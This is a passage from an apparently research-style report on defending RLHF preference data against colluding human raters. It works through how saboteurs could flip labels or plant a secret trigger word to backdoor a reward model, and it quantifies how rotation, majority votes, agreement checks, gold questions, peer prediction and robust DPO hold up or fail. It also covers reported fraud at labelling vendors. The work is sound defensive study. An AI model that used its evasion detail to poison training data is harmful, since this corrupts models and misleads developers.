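Now suppose the platform sends each prompt to someone else, chosen at random. The colluders still write 213 prompts, but each prompt has only a 4 in 999 chance of reaching another colluder, so they can expect to control both the prompt and the rating on about 0.85 comparisons. For larger groups, if the writer and the rater are each corrupt with probability f, both are corrupt in about f² of cases. Here f² is 0.0025%, or about one comparison in the whole dataset.

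To get back to 0.5%, the group needs f² = 0.005, or f = 7.1%. That takes about 71 colluders instead of 5, or one person with 71 accounts. Reaching 5% takes about 224 colluders instead of 50. The split multiplies the number of colluders needed by about 14 in the first case and 4.5 in the second, so it helps most against small groups.

These figures probably understate the difficulty of planting a secret word. A group of 224 would write 22.4% of the prompts, and honest raters would judge more than three-quarters of those. If the group put the word into all its prompts, it would poison 5% of the dataset, but true labels would still outnumber false ones on the prompts with the word. The harmless answer would therefore still score higher. The group would need more than half the workforce, or some way of steering its prompts to allies, to reverse that result.

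### What happens when workers choose

Steering is easy on a platform where workers pick their tasks from a list. The five colluders can tell each other which prompts to pick, which brings them back to 213 comparisons.

Academic conferences have the same problem, because reviewers can ask for ("bid on") particular papers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, proved two results about it and tested them on simulated conferences. Under random assignment, a paper's chance of reaching one of its author's allies falls as the pool of reviewers grows. If the system grants each ally's request with probability π, and the author has m allies, that chance is at least

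1 − (1 − π)^m

however large the pool is. With 10,000 reviewers, a ring of 20 got 0.243% of its papers accepted through collusion under random assignment, and 71% when the system granted 30% of allies' requests.

The same reasoning applies to prompts and raters. In the worked example each colluder has four allies.

| How a prompt gets its rater | Chance that a colluder's prompt reaches a colluder | Comparisons the five control |
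|---|---|---|
| The writer rates it | 100% | 213 |
| Random choice among all 1,000 | 0.4% | 1 |
| Random choice within a team of 20 that includes all five | 21% | 45 |
| The platform grants 10% of requests | 35% | 74 |
| The platform grants 30% of requests | 76% | 162 |
| Workers choose freely | 100% | 213 |

The team of 20 is a realistic worry. A vendor may have only a few people who can judge medical questions in Swahili, and friends who joined together may well be on the same team. The risk depends on how many people could have received the prompt, so a large workforce elsewhere in the company doesn't help. Requests are also more dangerous than they look, because the platform could grant no more than about one in 400 if it is to keep the chance of reaching an ally below 1%.

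Random assignment also makes it harder for colluders to enforce their agreements. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) works this out for conferences. It describes reviewers who have never met recruiting each other on WhatsApp, Telegram and X to exchange high scores. These strangers need to know whether a partner kept the bargain, but when assignment is random, they can't tell a partner who never asked for the paper from one who asked and lost the draw, so they don't know whom to punish. Saboteurs of preference data might not need this policing, though, if they share a goal or one person is paying all of them.

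Xing and Brian cite earlier research in which adding randomness, by limiting the odds of any particular match, reduced the quality of the fit between reviewers and papers by 5% to 15%. A rule that two people may never rate each other's prompts reduces the fit less. It stops a pair of friends from colluding, but not a ring of three in which each person rates the next one's prompts.

### What rotation adds

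Suppose the platform instead sorts the 1,000 workers at random into 500 fixed pairs, and partners rate each other's prompts for the whole project. Five colluders can form ten possible pairs, each with a 1 in 999 chance of occurring. So about 99% of the time the colluders get nothing, and about 1% of the time two of them get 85 comparisons. The average is 0.85, the same as with a new random partner for every comparison, so rotation doesn't change the average damage from a conspiracy that already exists.

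Rotating partners makes recruiting an accomplice much less useful to a saboteur. With fixed pairs, a saboteur who recruits their partner controls 85 comparisons. Three such pairs control 255, more than the original five people did when they rated their own prompts. If the platform draws a new partner for every comparison, two colluders share, on average, one comparison per twelve projects of this size.

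Weekly rotation falls in between. Over a ten-week project, each partner gives the saboteur access to eight or nine comparisons, so controlling all 85 means approaching ten people. If each had a 10% chance of reporting the approach (an illustrative figure), the saboteur would approach all ten without being reported about 35% of the time.

None of this protects against plain label flips. Five colluders who only rate can still flip all 213 labels they handle, regardless of who wrote the prompts or how often partners change. Stopping them requires a second person to rate the same items.

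### Three raters and a majority vote

The obvious remedy is to have three people judge each comparison and go with the majority. The colluders then decide the result when they hold at least two of the three seats. The chance of exactly two is 3f²(1 − f), since the honest rater can be in any of the three seats, and the chance of three is f³. Added together, these give

3f² − 2f³.

At f = 0.5%, this comes to 0.0075%, or about 3 comparisons instead of 213. It would take about 41 colluders to control 0.5% of the dataset and about 135 to control 5%.

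That calculation assumes that honest raters never make mistakes, but they often do. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) cites a 63% agreement rate among Anthropic's raters on helpfulness. Two people who each independently pick the better answer with probability a will agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which is 62.5% when a = 75%. People are also inconsistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side in only 68% of them.

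One corrupt member is enough to do a lot of harm to a panel of three raters. Suppose honest raters are right 75% of the time. Three of them produce a wrong majority with probability 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or 15.6%. If a colluder who always votes for the worse answer replaces one of them, the majority is wrong whenever at least one of the other two errs, which has probability 1 − 0.75², or 43.8%.

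The five colluders also vote on more comparisons, about 638 instead of 213, because collecting three judgments per comparison triples every rater's work. The table counts the wrong labels they add beyond the ones that honest raters would have produced.

| Honest raters' error rate | Extra wrong labels, one rater per comparison | Extra wrong labels, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 213 | 3 |
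| 5% | 202 | 60 |
| 10% | 191 | 105 |
| 25% | 159 | 180 |

In the last row, the majority vote makes label flips slightly more damaging, as it does whenever honest raters are wrong more than about 21% of the time. The vote still improves the data overall, since it reduces honest error from 25% to 15.6%, but it no longer has the squaring effect against label flips.

The share of false labels on the attacker's prompts matters as well as the total number of wrong labels. A rater who writes prompts containing a secret word and rates them alone can give every one a false label. If two honest colleagues join the panel, only 43.8% of those labels are false, so the better answer still scores higher. By the score formula, its lead is just 0.25, compared with 1.69 for an all-honest panel.

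Honest mistakes are also spread unevenly. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers disagreed more on ambiguous texts than on clear ones. Agreement of 62.5% could equally come from a dataset where a quarter of the comparisons are obvious to everyone and annotators choose at random on the rest. A lone colluder on a panel could then not change the result on the obvious quarter, and it is debatable whether the rest have a right answer to corrupt. Real data presumably lie somewhere between this extreme and evenly spread mistakes, and a majority vote protects clear-cut comparisons, including most blatantly dangerous answers, much better than the last row of the table suggests.

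Developers can reduce some of this error just by giving annotators clearer instructions. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) told its three annotators per item to look for omissions and concentrate on major faults, and the rate at which they avoided contradicting each other on comparisons rose from 63% to 75%. Besides improving quality, clear instructions leave a saboteur fewer honest mistakes to exploit.

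### Keeping only the comparisons that two raters agree on

A stricter rule is to ask two people and discard the comparison if they disagree. Two honest raters are both right 56.25% of the time and both wrong 6.25% of the time, so the rule discards 37.5% of comparisons even when both raters are honest. Of the labels that remain, 10% are wrong, a lower error rate than the majority vote gives.

The agreement rule works moderately well against scattered label flips. The five colluders add about 80 wrong labels to the surviving data, half as many as with a single rater. But the rule has a serious flaw if the prompt writer is one of the two raters. A saboteur who plants a secret word always votes for the harmful answer, so the comparison survives only if the honest second rater agrees by mistake. Every surviving comparison that contains the word then has a false label. In the worked example, about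 53 of the 213 would survive. That is far fewer than the smallest dose Rando and Tramèr tried and might not be enough, but a larger group of colluders could plant more. If two people other than the writer do the rating, both are almost certainly honest, and about 90% of the surviving labels on the planted prompts are right. The agreement rule is therefore safe only if different people write and rate each prompt.

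The cost depends on the price of each judgment. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 to $1.55 per human comparison by dividing crowd workers' pay in an earlier project by the number of samples. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair. The lower range is probably closer to the price of a second opinion on an existing comparison.

| Rule | Judgments per finished comparison | Wrong labels if all raters are honest | Added cost for 42,530 comparisons at $0.10–$0.70 a judgment | Added cost at $1.30 |
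|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1 | 25% | – | – |
| Two raters, and a third if they differ | 2.4 | 15.6% | $5,800–$40,900 | $76,000 |
| Three raters every time | 3 | 15.6% | $8,500–$59,500 | $110,600 |
| Two raters, replacing every discarded comparison | 3.2 | 10% | $9,400–$65,500 | $121,600 |

Calling in a third rater only when the first two disagree gives the same result as always using three, because two matching votes are already a majority. This saves about a fifth of the work. The third rater shouldn't know there is a tie, because a colluder who knew would realize their vote was decisive.

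A large developer could easily afford any of these sums, although they grow in proportion to the dataset. The stronger objection is that the same money could buy computer-generated comparisons instead. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of one such comparison on helpfulness at about one cent, and at every budget where they tested both kinds, models trained on the computer-generated data did at least as well as those trained on human data.

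### Why agreement checks miss a careful saboteur

Once two people rate the same comparisons, a vendor can also calculate how often each rater agrees with colleagues and investigate those with low agreement rates. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyzed how well this works in *How Humans Help LLMs*. The number of agreements follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, and in preference data the probability of agreement on each comparison is only slightly above one half.

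An honest rater with 43 comparisons and a 62.5% chance of agreement on each can expect about 27 agreements, with a standard deviation of about three. Someone who clicks at random can expect 21 or 22, which is less than two standard deviations lower. A saboteur might rate 39 comparisons honestly and reverse an honest judgment on the other four. The chance of agreement on those four falls from 62.5% to 37.5%, which lowers the expected number of agreements by one, about a third of the standard deviation in an honest rater's score. A saboteur who never mistakes which answer is worse would lose one and a half agreements.

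More data would help, but the vendor would need an impractical amount. To catch this saboteur 80% of the time while wrongly flagging 5% of honest raters, it would need about 2,700 double-rated comparisons from each person, instead of 43. In a workforce of 1,000, that 5% would be about 50 honest people. Liu and colleagues studied the easier problem of identifying careless raters and found that it took 100 to 500 inspected items per person on three of four real datasets. They note that a company able to pay experts for that much checking could have the experts do the rating instead.

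Their alternative is to show some items to the same rater twice and check for consistency. This avoids differing tastes and is a sensible way to detect people who click at random, but a saboteur who flips the same items both times would pass.

A saboteur can do even better by choosing which comparisons to flip. If honest raters pick the better answer with probability a, reversing a judgment lowers its chance of agreeing with another honest rater's by (2a − 1)². That is 81 percentage points on an easy comparison where a = 95%, 25 points where a = 75%, and zero where a = 50%. Automated checks are also weak on close comparisons. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the correlation between one reward model's scores and human scores was 0.25 over 500 comparisons, and 0.11 over the 65% on which people disagreed most. Each flip on a close comparison is harmless by itself, but many could add up if they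 all favoured, say, longer answers or a particular company.

Agreement checks are still worth having because they limit how many judgments a saboteur can reverse without being noticed. Someone who reverses all 43 can expect about 16 agreements, which is more than three standard deviations below normal and would stand out even among 1,000 people. If the five colluders reverse four judgments each, they reverse only 20 in total, and getting back to 213 would take about 53 people.

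### When honest raters make the same mistakes

All of these figures assume that honest raters err independently, as if each tossed a separate coin. Raters who work for the same vendor, under the same pressure and with the same instructions, may not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply a standard correction from survey statistics. If raters work in groups of n and the correlation between judgments within a group is ρ, dividing the number of raters by

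1 + (n − 1)ρ

gives the number of independent raters they are worth. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, and 1,000 raters are worth about 48. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose 0.1 as an illustration, and they say that nobody has measured the correlation among people who rate AI answers.

Even a small correlation between raters' errors weakens dual review. At a correlation of 0.1, two honest raters are both wrong on 8.1% of comparisons instead of 6.25%, so more errors pass the agreement rule. Correlation also makes collusion harder to recognise. An auditor who looks for groups of raters with the same odd preferences will find saboteurs, but also honest teams that shared a training session or an exhausting week.

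A bias that raters share is worse, because adding raters doesn't average it out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found such a bias in a dataset where 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. The more inconsistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, so their inconsistency made the results more lenient. On a panel of three, a lone colluder wins most of the votes once the two honest raters are each wrong more than 29% of the time, and an error rate of 25% is already close to that. A saboteur who wants a more permissive model would push in the direction honest raters already lean.

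Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Whoever decides which raters to exclude therefore has far more influence over the data than five colluding raters do, and that decision needs a second person's approval as much as any label does. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend graded treatment, such as giving unstable answers less weight, over excluding raters. They note that nobody yet knows whether this produces better reward models.

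AI tools create a newer kind of shared error. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with 410 annotators, those who saw a language model's suggestions moved strongly towards them. Two raters who see the same suggestion, or who both secretly ask a chatbot, are no longer giving independent opinions. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) describes a test that can expose such copying by comparing raters' answers with a chatbot's, but the test is much less reliable if the rater used a different chatbot.

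Replacing the second human with several AI judges doesn't restore independence either. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on the same 5% of the items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole test.

### Disagreement that nobody should overrule

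Raters can disagree for good reasons, so many people who study human feedback would object to counting every minority vote as an error or an attack, as this section has done so far. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined it to form Malaysia. A majority vote would keep only one of these answers.

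Twenty Malaysians marked answers to 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the prompts, two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three people. But the participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and people accepting answers at random at that rate would produce about 80%. The written reasons are better evidence, since participants often gave a coherent local or practical justification for an answer that a majority vote would have dropped. The participants also didn't have to say which answer was better, and someone who accepts two answers may still prefer one.

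Whether overruling a rater loses anything depends on why the developer asked for the rating. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons. Raters may apply the designers' own standards to more cases than the designers have time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or, as representatives of the public, they may have some authority of their own to decide how the model behaves. In the first case the designers can overrule them freely, and on factual questions a majority vote is defensible. But if the aim is to learn what a community thinks, or to let its representatives decide, Coyne argues that gold questions and agreement scores are the wrong tools, because there is no reason to expect people to agree.

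This is a serious objection to discarding disputed comparisons, but a weaker one to dual review in general. A developer can collect several judgments, keep every comparison, and record how people voted. Where the aim is to represent a population, Coyne suggests passing on the percentage of votes instead of a yes or no. In the worked example, that would give the five colluders the same influence as with one rater per comparison, and slightly less than under a majority vote. Coyne also recommends treating kinds of judgment differently, which would let a developer require agreement about dangerous requests, where secret-word attacks do the most harm, and preserve disagreement about tone or politics.

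Keeping the split votes can help catch saboteurs. Three honest raters fail to agree unanimously on 56% of comparisons, so flagging every dispute would yield about 24,000, too many to re-examine one by one. But an investigator can group the disputes by the words in their prompts instead of by rater. If a saboteur planted a word in 213 prompts and sat on the panel for each of them, about 200 of those panels would be split, compared with about 120 for an ordinary word. That difference is eleven standard deviations, far too large to be chance, even though each saboteur's own agreement score might look unremarkable.

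## Studies of collusion and fake accounts in paid crowd work

The calculations so far assume that some raters collude and that nobody knows which ones. Studies of crowdsourcing, in which companies post small paid tasks online for almost anyone to take, give some evidence about how real colluders behave and how easily they can be found. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018), a review of the research, found that platforms could not reliably check the quality of work or stop cheating.

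Most of this research is about people who cheat for money, either on questions with a right answer or on product ratings, so some of the defenses work poorly against sabotage of preference data.

### Workers who copy for pay

Real data on collusion is scarce because colluders rarely confess. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) uses data from a large online retailer that asked 123 people to rate 20 products from 1 to 10. Thirty-six of the raters later admitted to colluding, in about six groups of two to eleven people. In such groups, one person rates the products and the others copy the ratings with small changes. The dataset over-represents colluders, so it can't be used to estimate how common copying is.

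To find colluders, the team subtracted each product's average rating from everyone's scores, leaving how far each person differed from the average. They then measured how similar these differences were for every pair of people, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, and flagged pairs above 0.85. This caught about 95% of the colluders. About one in seven of the people flagged had not admitted to copying, though some of them may have copied without admitting it.

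The copiers apparently did not mean to influence the results, but their extra votes moved the average rating by at least 5.3% for half the products and by 17.9% in the worst case. Counting each detected group as one person reduced the typical error to 0.7% and the largest to 2.9%.

Saboteurs would be harder to find this way. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues note that someone trying to promote or discredit a product will typically rate most products near the average and give extreme scores to only a few targets. Two such people would look unrelated on nearly everything they rated.

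Other workers label items without reading them. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes hiring people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a large crowdsourcing site, to label Reddit posts. The team accepted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more, yet several of the most prolific ones did this. Agreement between workers in the first two batches was 0.75 and 0.71, below the 0.80 the team had expected. According to the paper, the approval requirement failed to screen out these workers because approval rates stay high when many employers fear bad reviews from workers whose tasks they reject.

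The team removed workers who agreed with the majority less than a quarter of the time. Later it hired only people who had labelled at least 20 posts and agreed with the majority on at least half of them. These rules are a sensible way to exclude people who don't read the posts, but they would not exclude colluders who often form the majority.

### How colluders come to look reliable

A majority vote gives careful and careless workers equal weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed weighting workers by their estimated reliability, and many current methods build on theirs. In simplified form, the algorithm takes a majority vote on every question, measures how often each worker agreed with the results, and then repeats the vote with more weight for those who agreed most. It continues until the answers stop changing. Nobody has to supply the correct answers, because careful workers tend to agree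 with each other.

Colluders agree with each other, as honest workers do, and the computer can't distinguish the two kinds of agreement. Suppose seven people answer a long list of two-choice questions. Four are honest, work independently and are right 70% of the time. The other three submit the same randomly chosen answer to each question.

| | Each colluder | Each honest worker |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 70% |
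| Agreement with the first majority vote | 88% | 62% |
| Weight in the second vote | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Combined weight of the whole group | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Agreement with the second vote | 100% | 50% |

The colluders start with three of the four votes they need, so they win whenever at least one honest worker picks the same answer. This makes them appear 88% reliable. The standard weight for a worker with estimated accuracy a is log(a/(1 − a)), which gives the three colluders nearly three times the combined weight of the four honest workers. From the second vote onwards, the colluders decide every question, and the honest workers appear to be guessing.

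The simple majority would have been right 62% of the time, but the weighted vote is right only 50% of the time. Counting the three colluders as one person would have raised the simple majority's accuracy to 78%.

*Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* (Song, Liu and Zhang, 2021) reports simulations with ten workers, of whom three or five colluded. The honest workers were right 70% of the time. Methods that weight workers by estimated reliability tended to treat the colluders as experts. When five colluders always submitted the same random answer, both the majority vote and the weighted methods were right only about half the time. When the shared answer was usually wrong, these methods could do worse than guessing.

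A small group that always lied was easier to handle. When three workers answered every question wrong, one of the weighting methods worked very well, because reversing their votes gave the right answers. But when the same three lied together on half the questions and answered the rest honestly and independently, the method failed to identify them.

*Blackbox Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (2023) points out that earlier researchers mostly assumed attackers would answer at random or contradict everyone else. Reliability weighting easily catches such attackers. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) also criticize most methods for focusing on unreliable workers and neglecting deliberate attacks. A saboteur who rates almost everything honestly would earn a high weight, which would give their few dishonest comparisons more influence.

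### Adding colluders until they supply half the labels

Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, tested how much collusion these methods could withstand. They took four public datasets with known answers, each with 177 to 800 questions and 10 or 20 real answers per question. Then they added simulated colluders who answered every question, all with the same randomly chosen answer, until the colluders supplied half of all labels.

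When the added workers gave matching answers, accuracy fell significantly in all four datasets, both for the majority vote and for two methods that weight workers by reliability. In a separate test, the added workers answered at random without coordinating, and the weighted methods lost little accuracy. The same number of worthless answers therefore did much more damage when they matched.

The researchers improved the results by giving an answer less weight when the worker was likely to have answered that question. This reduced the influence of the simulated colluders because they answered every question, while real workers answered only some. This weighting would probably do little against someone who spread the same work across many accounts, each with an ordinary workload.

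### Estimating who colludes from the answers alone

Song and colleagues tried to detect collusion and find the right answers at the same time. For each pair of workers, their method estimates how often the two would agree if they worked independently, given each worker's apparent accuracy. If the two agree more often than that, the method raises the estimated probability that they collude and gives less weight to the answers they share. In the simulation where five of ten workers always submitted the same random answer, the method raised accuracy from about 50% to more than 80%, provided there were enough questions.

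The method failed when five of the ten workers answered every question wrongly. The votes split evenly, and nothing in the labels showed which half was honest. The method starts by assuming that most workers are honest, which doesn't break the tie when half of them always lie. Song and colleagues note that a few gold questions would easily expose such a group.

Results on real data were less encouraging. In one dataset, 39 people had labeled photographs of birds as one of two species. The method flagged 446, 305 or none of the 741 pairs of workers as colluding, depending on which of three models of an honest worker the researchers chose. The model that produced no flags also identified the birds most accurately, at 88%. Most of the 446 pairs were therefore probably honest workers who found the same photographs difficult.

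The choice of model also mattered in a dataset of duck photographs. When the researchers gave the method the proportion of photographs that showed ducks, allowing for collusion raised accuracy from 61% to 97% under one model and lowered it from 59% to 41% under another. They could compare the models because they knew the right answers, which a vendor collecting preferences usually doesn't. A high estimated probability of collusion is a good reason to re-check two people's work, but not to dismiss them.

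### Groups that recognise gold questions

Gold questions can resolve some of these ambiguities, but only if raters can't identify them. Writing them takes time, so companies tend to have a small set and show each one to many people. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, built a system to exploit this reuse. Workers install a browser plug-in that shares information through a server, and the system works out which questions are probably gold. It could still identify them when the company randomised the gold questions or generated them by computer.

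*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020) tested the system on real data from a popular crowdsourcing platform. It reports that workers who used the system spent more time on the flagged questions but did not neglect the others, so overall quality improved. That is mildly reassuring about workers who only want to get paid, but a saboteur would use the same flags to decide which questions were safe to answer falsely.

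A gold question is harder to recognise if no more raters see it than see an ordinary comparison. In the earlier example, 1,000 raters judged 42,530 comparisons. If three raters judge each comparison and every rater also answers 20 gold questions, the vendor needs about 6,700 gold questions so that no more than three raters see each one. This is roughly one gold question for every six real comparisons.

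A vendor could take some gold questions from comparisons that people have already judged. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes selecting preference comparisons whose answers are highly certain, but notes that groups of colluding raters can defeat gold questions. The answers need to be certain because raters shouldn't lose pay over a matter of taste. But this leaves close comparisons unchecked, and those are the safest for a saboteur to flip. Gold questions are also unlikely to expose a secret-word attack, since the vendor doesn't know which word to put in them.

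### Several accounts, one person

One person with five accounts produces labels that look the same as those of five friends who copy from each other. Song and colleagues group the two cases together, and KhudaBukhsh's team designed its method to catch both. Detection based on labels therefore has an advantage over separation of duties, dual review and rotation, which all rely on different accounts belonging to different people.

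In 2014, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues thought that some attacks using automated or false identities were much less likely in paid work than on review sites, because paid platforms check workers' identities. A market in rented accounts weakens that protection. Workers can also find partners for collusion outside the platform. Song and colleagues cite research in which a large proportion of workers on sites such as Mechanical Turk communicated and collaborated through outside forums.

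Running many accounts takes work, though. In the worked example, one person needed 71 accounts to control both the prompt and the rating on 0.5% of the comparisons. Those accounts would have to rate about 3,000 comparisons, which at five minutes each is more than six weeks of full-time work.

A chatbot could do most of that rating, so the saboteur would only have to rate the targets. The accounts would then resemble a group copying from one leader, the chatbot. Honest but lazy raters who all pasted in answers from the same chatbot would also resemble such a group. Reliability weighting could treat both groups as experts, as it did the three colluders in the example.

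### Paying people to agree

Vendors could also try to make dishonesty unprofitable. One method, peer prediction, bases a worker's bonus on how their answers compare with other workers' answers, so the vendor doesn't need to know the right ones. The simplest version pays whenever two workers agree, but if all workers always pick the answer on the left, they collect the bonus every time without reading anything.

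Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, use a payment rule from earlier work by Dasgupta and Ghosh that removes this incentive. For each comparison, the system picks another person at random from those who judged it, and calculates

bonus = M − L₁L₂ − (1 − L₁)(1 − L₂).

M is 1 if the two people agree on the comparison and 0 if they don't. L₁ and L₂ are the shares of "left" answers that each person gave on comparisons the other did not judge. The subtracted terms estimate how often they would agree by chance, so the rule pays only for agreement beyond that.

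If honest raters agree 62.5% of the time, as in the previous section, and each answer is equally likely to be the better one, the average bonuses are as follows.

| What all the raters do | Bonus for simple agreement | Bonus after subtracting chance agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Click at random | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always choose left | 1 | 0 |
| Judge honestly, then reverse every answer | 0.625 | 0.125 |
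| Follow a secret rule based on the prompt's wording | 1 | 0.5 |

Liu and Chen prove that if everyone else makes an effort and reports honestly, a worker can't gain by doing anything else. They also acknowledge that workers would earn just as much if they all reversed their answers. It is therefore impossible to tell from agreement alone whether workers always tell the truth or always lie. The search for colluders failed for the same reason when half the workers gave wrong answers.

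The last row of the table shows a more worrying case, in which raters secretly agree to choose left for some prompts and right for others. They match every time while still appearing to use both answers equally. Comparing each rater with a randomly chosen other rater makes this much less attractive. A colluder compared with an honest rater earns nothing on average from the secret rule, so the scheme pays better than honest work only if colluders make up more than a fifth of the raters. The threshold would be lower for colluders who also value the time saved by not reading the answers.

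If the platform shuffles the two answers separately for each rater, colluders can no longer match their ratings through a simple agreement such as "always choose left". Hiding item numbers, or giving each rater different ones, prevents colluders from using the numbers to coordinate. But raters have to read the prompt, so they can still recognise a shared item by its text.

In *A Misreport- and Collusion-Proof Crowdsourcing Mechanism without Quality Verification*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) designed payments to deter another kind of collusion, in which skilled workers hire less skilled ones to do their tasks. They found that adding workers could leave the employer worse off, because it creates more opportunities to collude and raises the payments needed to keep workers honest.

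These schemes all assume that workers want money. A saboteur who reverses four judgments out of 43 would lose about 19% of the expected bonus in the example above. That might discourage someone with a grudge, but not someone an outsider is paying to corrupt the data.

### Reward models that tolerate false labels

If a developer can't identify the saboteurs, it may still be able to limit the effect of their labels during training. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add an adjustable number δ to each comparison. The probability of the recorded choice becomes

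σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ).

A large δ means the training method has treated the label as a probable mistake, so the reward model no longer has to change its scores to fit that label. A penalty of λ times the size of each δ keeps most of them at zero.

This caps the push from any single label at λ. If λ is 0.5 and the reward model already scores the better answer three points higher, a flipped label's push falls from 0.95 to 0.5, while an honest label's stays at 0.05. The flipped label's push is then about 10 times as strong as the honest one's, rather than 20 times.

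Bukharin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with this change to direct preference optimisation (DPO), using Anthropic's public dialogue data and a set of Reddit summaries. Claude 3 Sonnet, used as a judge, rated the new model's answers above those of the model before preference training 64% of the time for dialogue and 62% for summaries, compared with 60% and 58% for ordinary DPO. The method treated 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels as outliers. It also did better than ordinary DPO after the team flipped 10% or 20% of the labels at random.

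A saboteur chooses which labels to flip. In a tougher test with simulated robots, the team reversed the comparisons where one choice was most clearly better. With about 6% of labels reversed, two of the three robots still reached at least 90% of their performance with a correct reward. With about 25% reversed, none exceeded 26%, although this was slightly better than ordinary training.

The method's mathematical guarantee also assumes that false labels become rarer as the dataset grows. For s false labels among n comparisons, the error bound contains a term proportional to s/n. If colluders always do 0.5% of the rating and flip every label, s/n stays at 0.5%, so collecting more data from the same workforce would reduce ordinary noise but not this term.

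The cap would probably not stop a secret-word attack either. As in the "marigold" example, no honest labels counteract the false ones, so even small effects add up. Once the reward model has learned to prefer the harmful answer after the secret word, the false labels match its scores and no longer look like outliers. Bukharin and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

### Finding colluders in preference data

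The methods for detecting copying need pairs of raters who have judged the same items. Nearly all of KhudaBukhsh's raters scored the same 20 products, but raters of preference data may have no comparisons in common. Even if three people judge each comparison, any two raters among 1,000 would share only about a quarter of a comparison on average. Random assignment makes collusion harder but also removes most of the evidence of it.

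A vendor could create some overlap by having every rater judge a common set of comparisons, but 20 comparisons would be too few for a large workforce. Two honest raters who agree 62.5% of the time have about a 0.7% chance of agreeing on at least 18 out of 20. A workforce of 1,000 raters has nearly 500,000 pairs, so about 3,400 honest pairs would agree that often by chance.

With 100 common comparisons, the vendor could look for pairs of workers that agree on at least 90, which would almost never happen by chance. This would require 100,000 extra judgments, which would cost $10,000 to $70,000 at the lower prices quoted in the previous section. A group could also easily recognise the common comparisons, for the same reason that it can recognise gold questions.

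Such a check would find copiers and many fake accounts, but it would miss saboteurs who coordinate on their targets and judge everything else independently. It could also flag honest people who share a background, such as two raters from Sabah who have never met.

A vendor that suspects two similar raters of colluding can, without proof, stop assigning them to the same comparisons or letting either rate the other's prompts. If the suspicion is wrong, neither rater loses pay and their opinions still count.

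## Reported fraud and sabotage at labelling firms and AI developers

Most publicly known misconduct in AI pipelines came to light through leaked documents, former workers, undercover messages and court cases, rather than through any of these statistical methods. People at labelling firms cheated to get paid, and employees at AI developers damaged models, changed a chatbot's instructions or stole documents. No one has reported that any of these people poisoned preference data, but the cases show how controls fail under ordinary working conditions.

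### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Scale AI is a large labelling vendor that hires contractors through its own platforms, including Remotasks and Outlier. Its Bulba Experts programme helped train Google's AI systems and called for specialists in the relevant fields. The magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about the programme, and Landymore summarises its findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and chatbot-generated text. Former contractors said that many of these contributors still got paid.

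A former manager whose job was to review and approve the work told Inc. that nobody checked contributors' backgrounds or whether they had the degrees that clients asked for. The vendor did separate some duties, with one team assigning contributors and another reviewing their work. But the manager recalled the assignment team sending 800 spammers to the review team at once, with too few people to track them down. If each of the 800 had submitted ten items a day and a review took five minutes (both figures are illustrative), checking everything would have required 83 full-time reviewers. Review by a separate team gives little protection when reviewers have only seconds for each item.

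Scale's countermeasures were crude. Memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, and the company told supervisors to check submissions with a tool that detects ChatGPT text. Excluding a country punishes its honest workers and gives all its workers a reason to rent an account registered elsewhere.

A Scale spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed "clear safeguards" that removed spam before customers received anything. Scale could have paid for a lot of spam and still filtered most of it out, and Landymore gives no figure for how much reached Google. Much of the spam was written text, so the case is weak evidence of how many comparisons were bad. It is better evidence of who could get in, since someone whose qualifications nobody had checked could join, submit nonsense and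 collect the pay. A saboteur who did careful work would have attracted far less attention than the spammers did.

### Project files that anyone could edit

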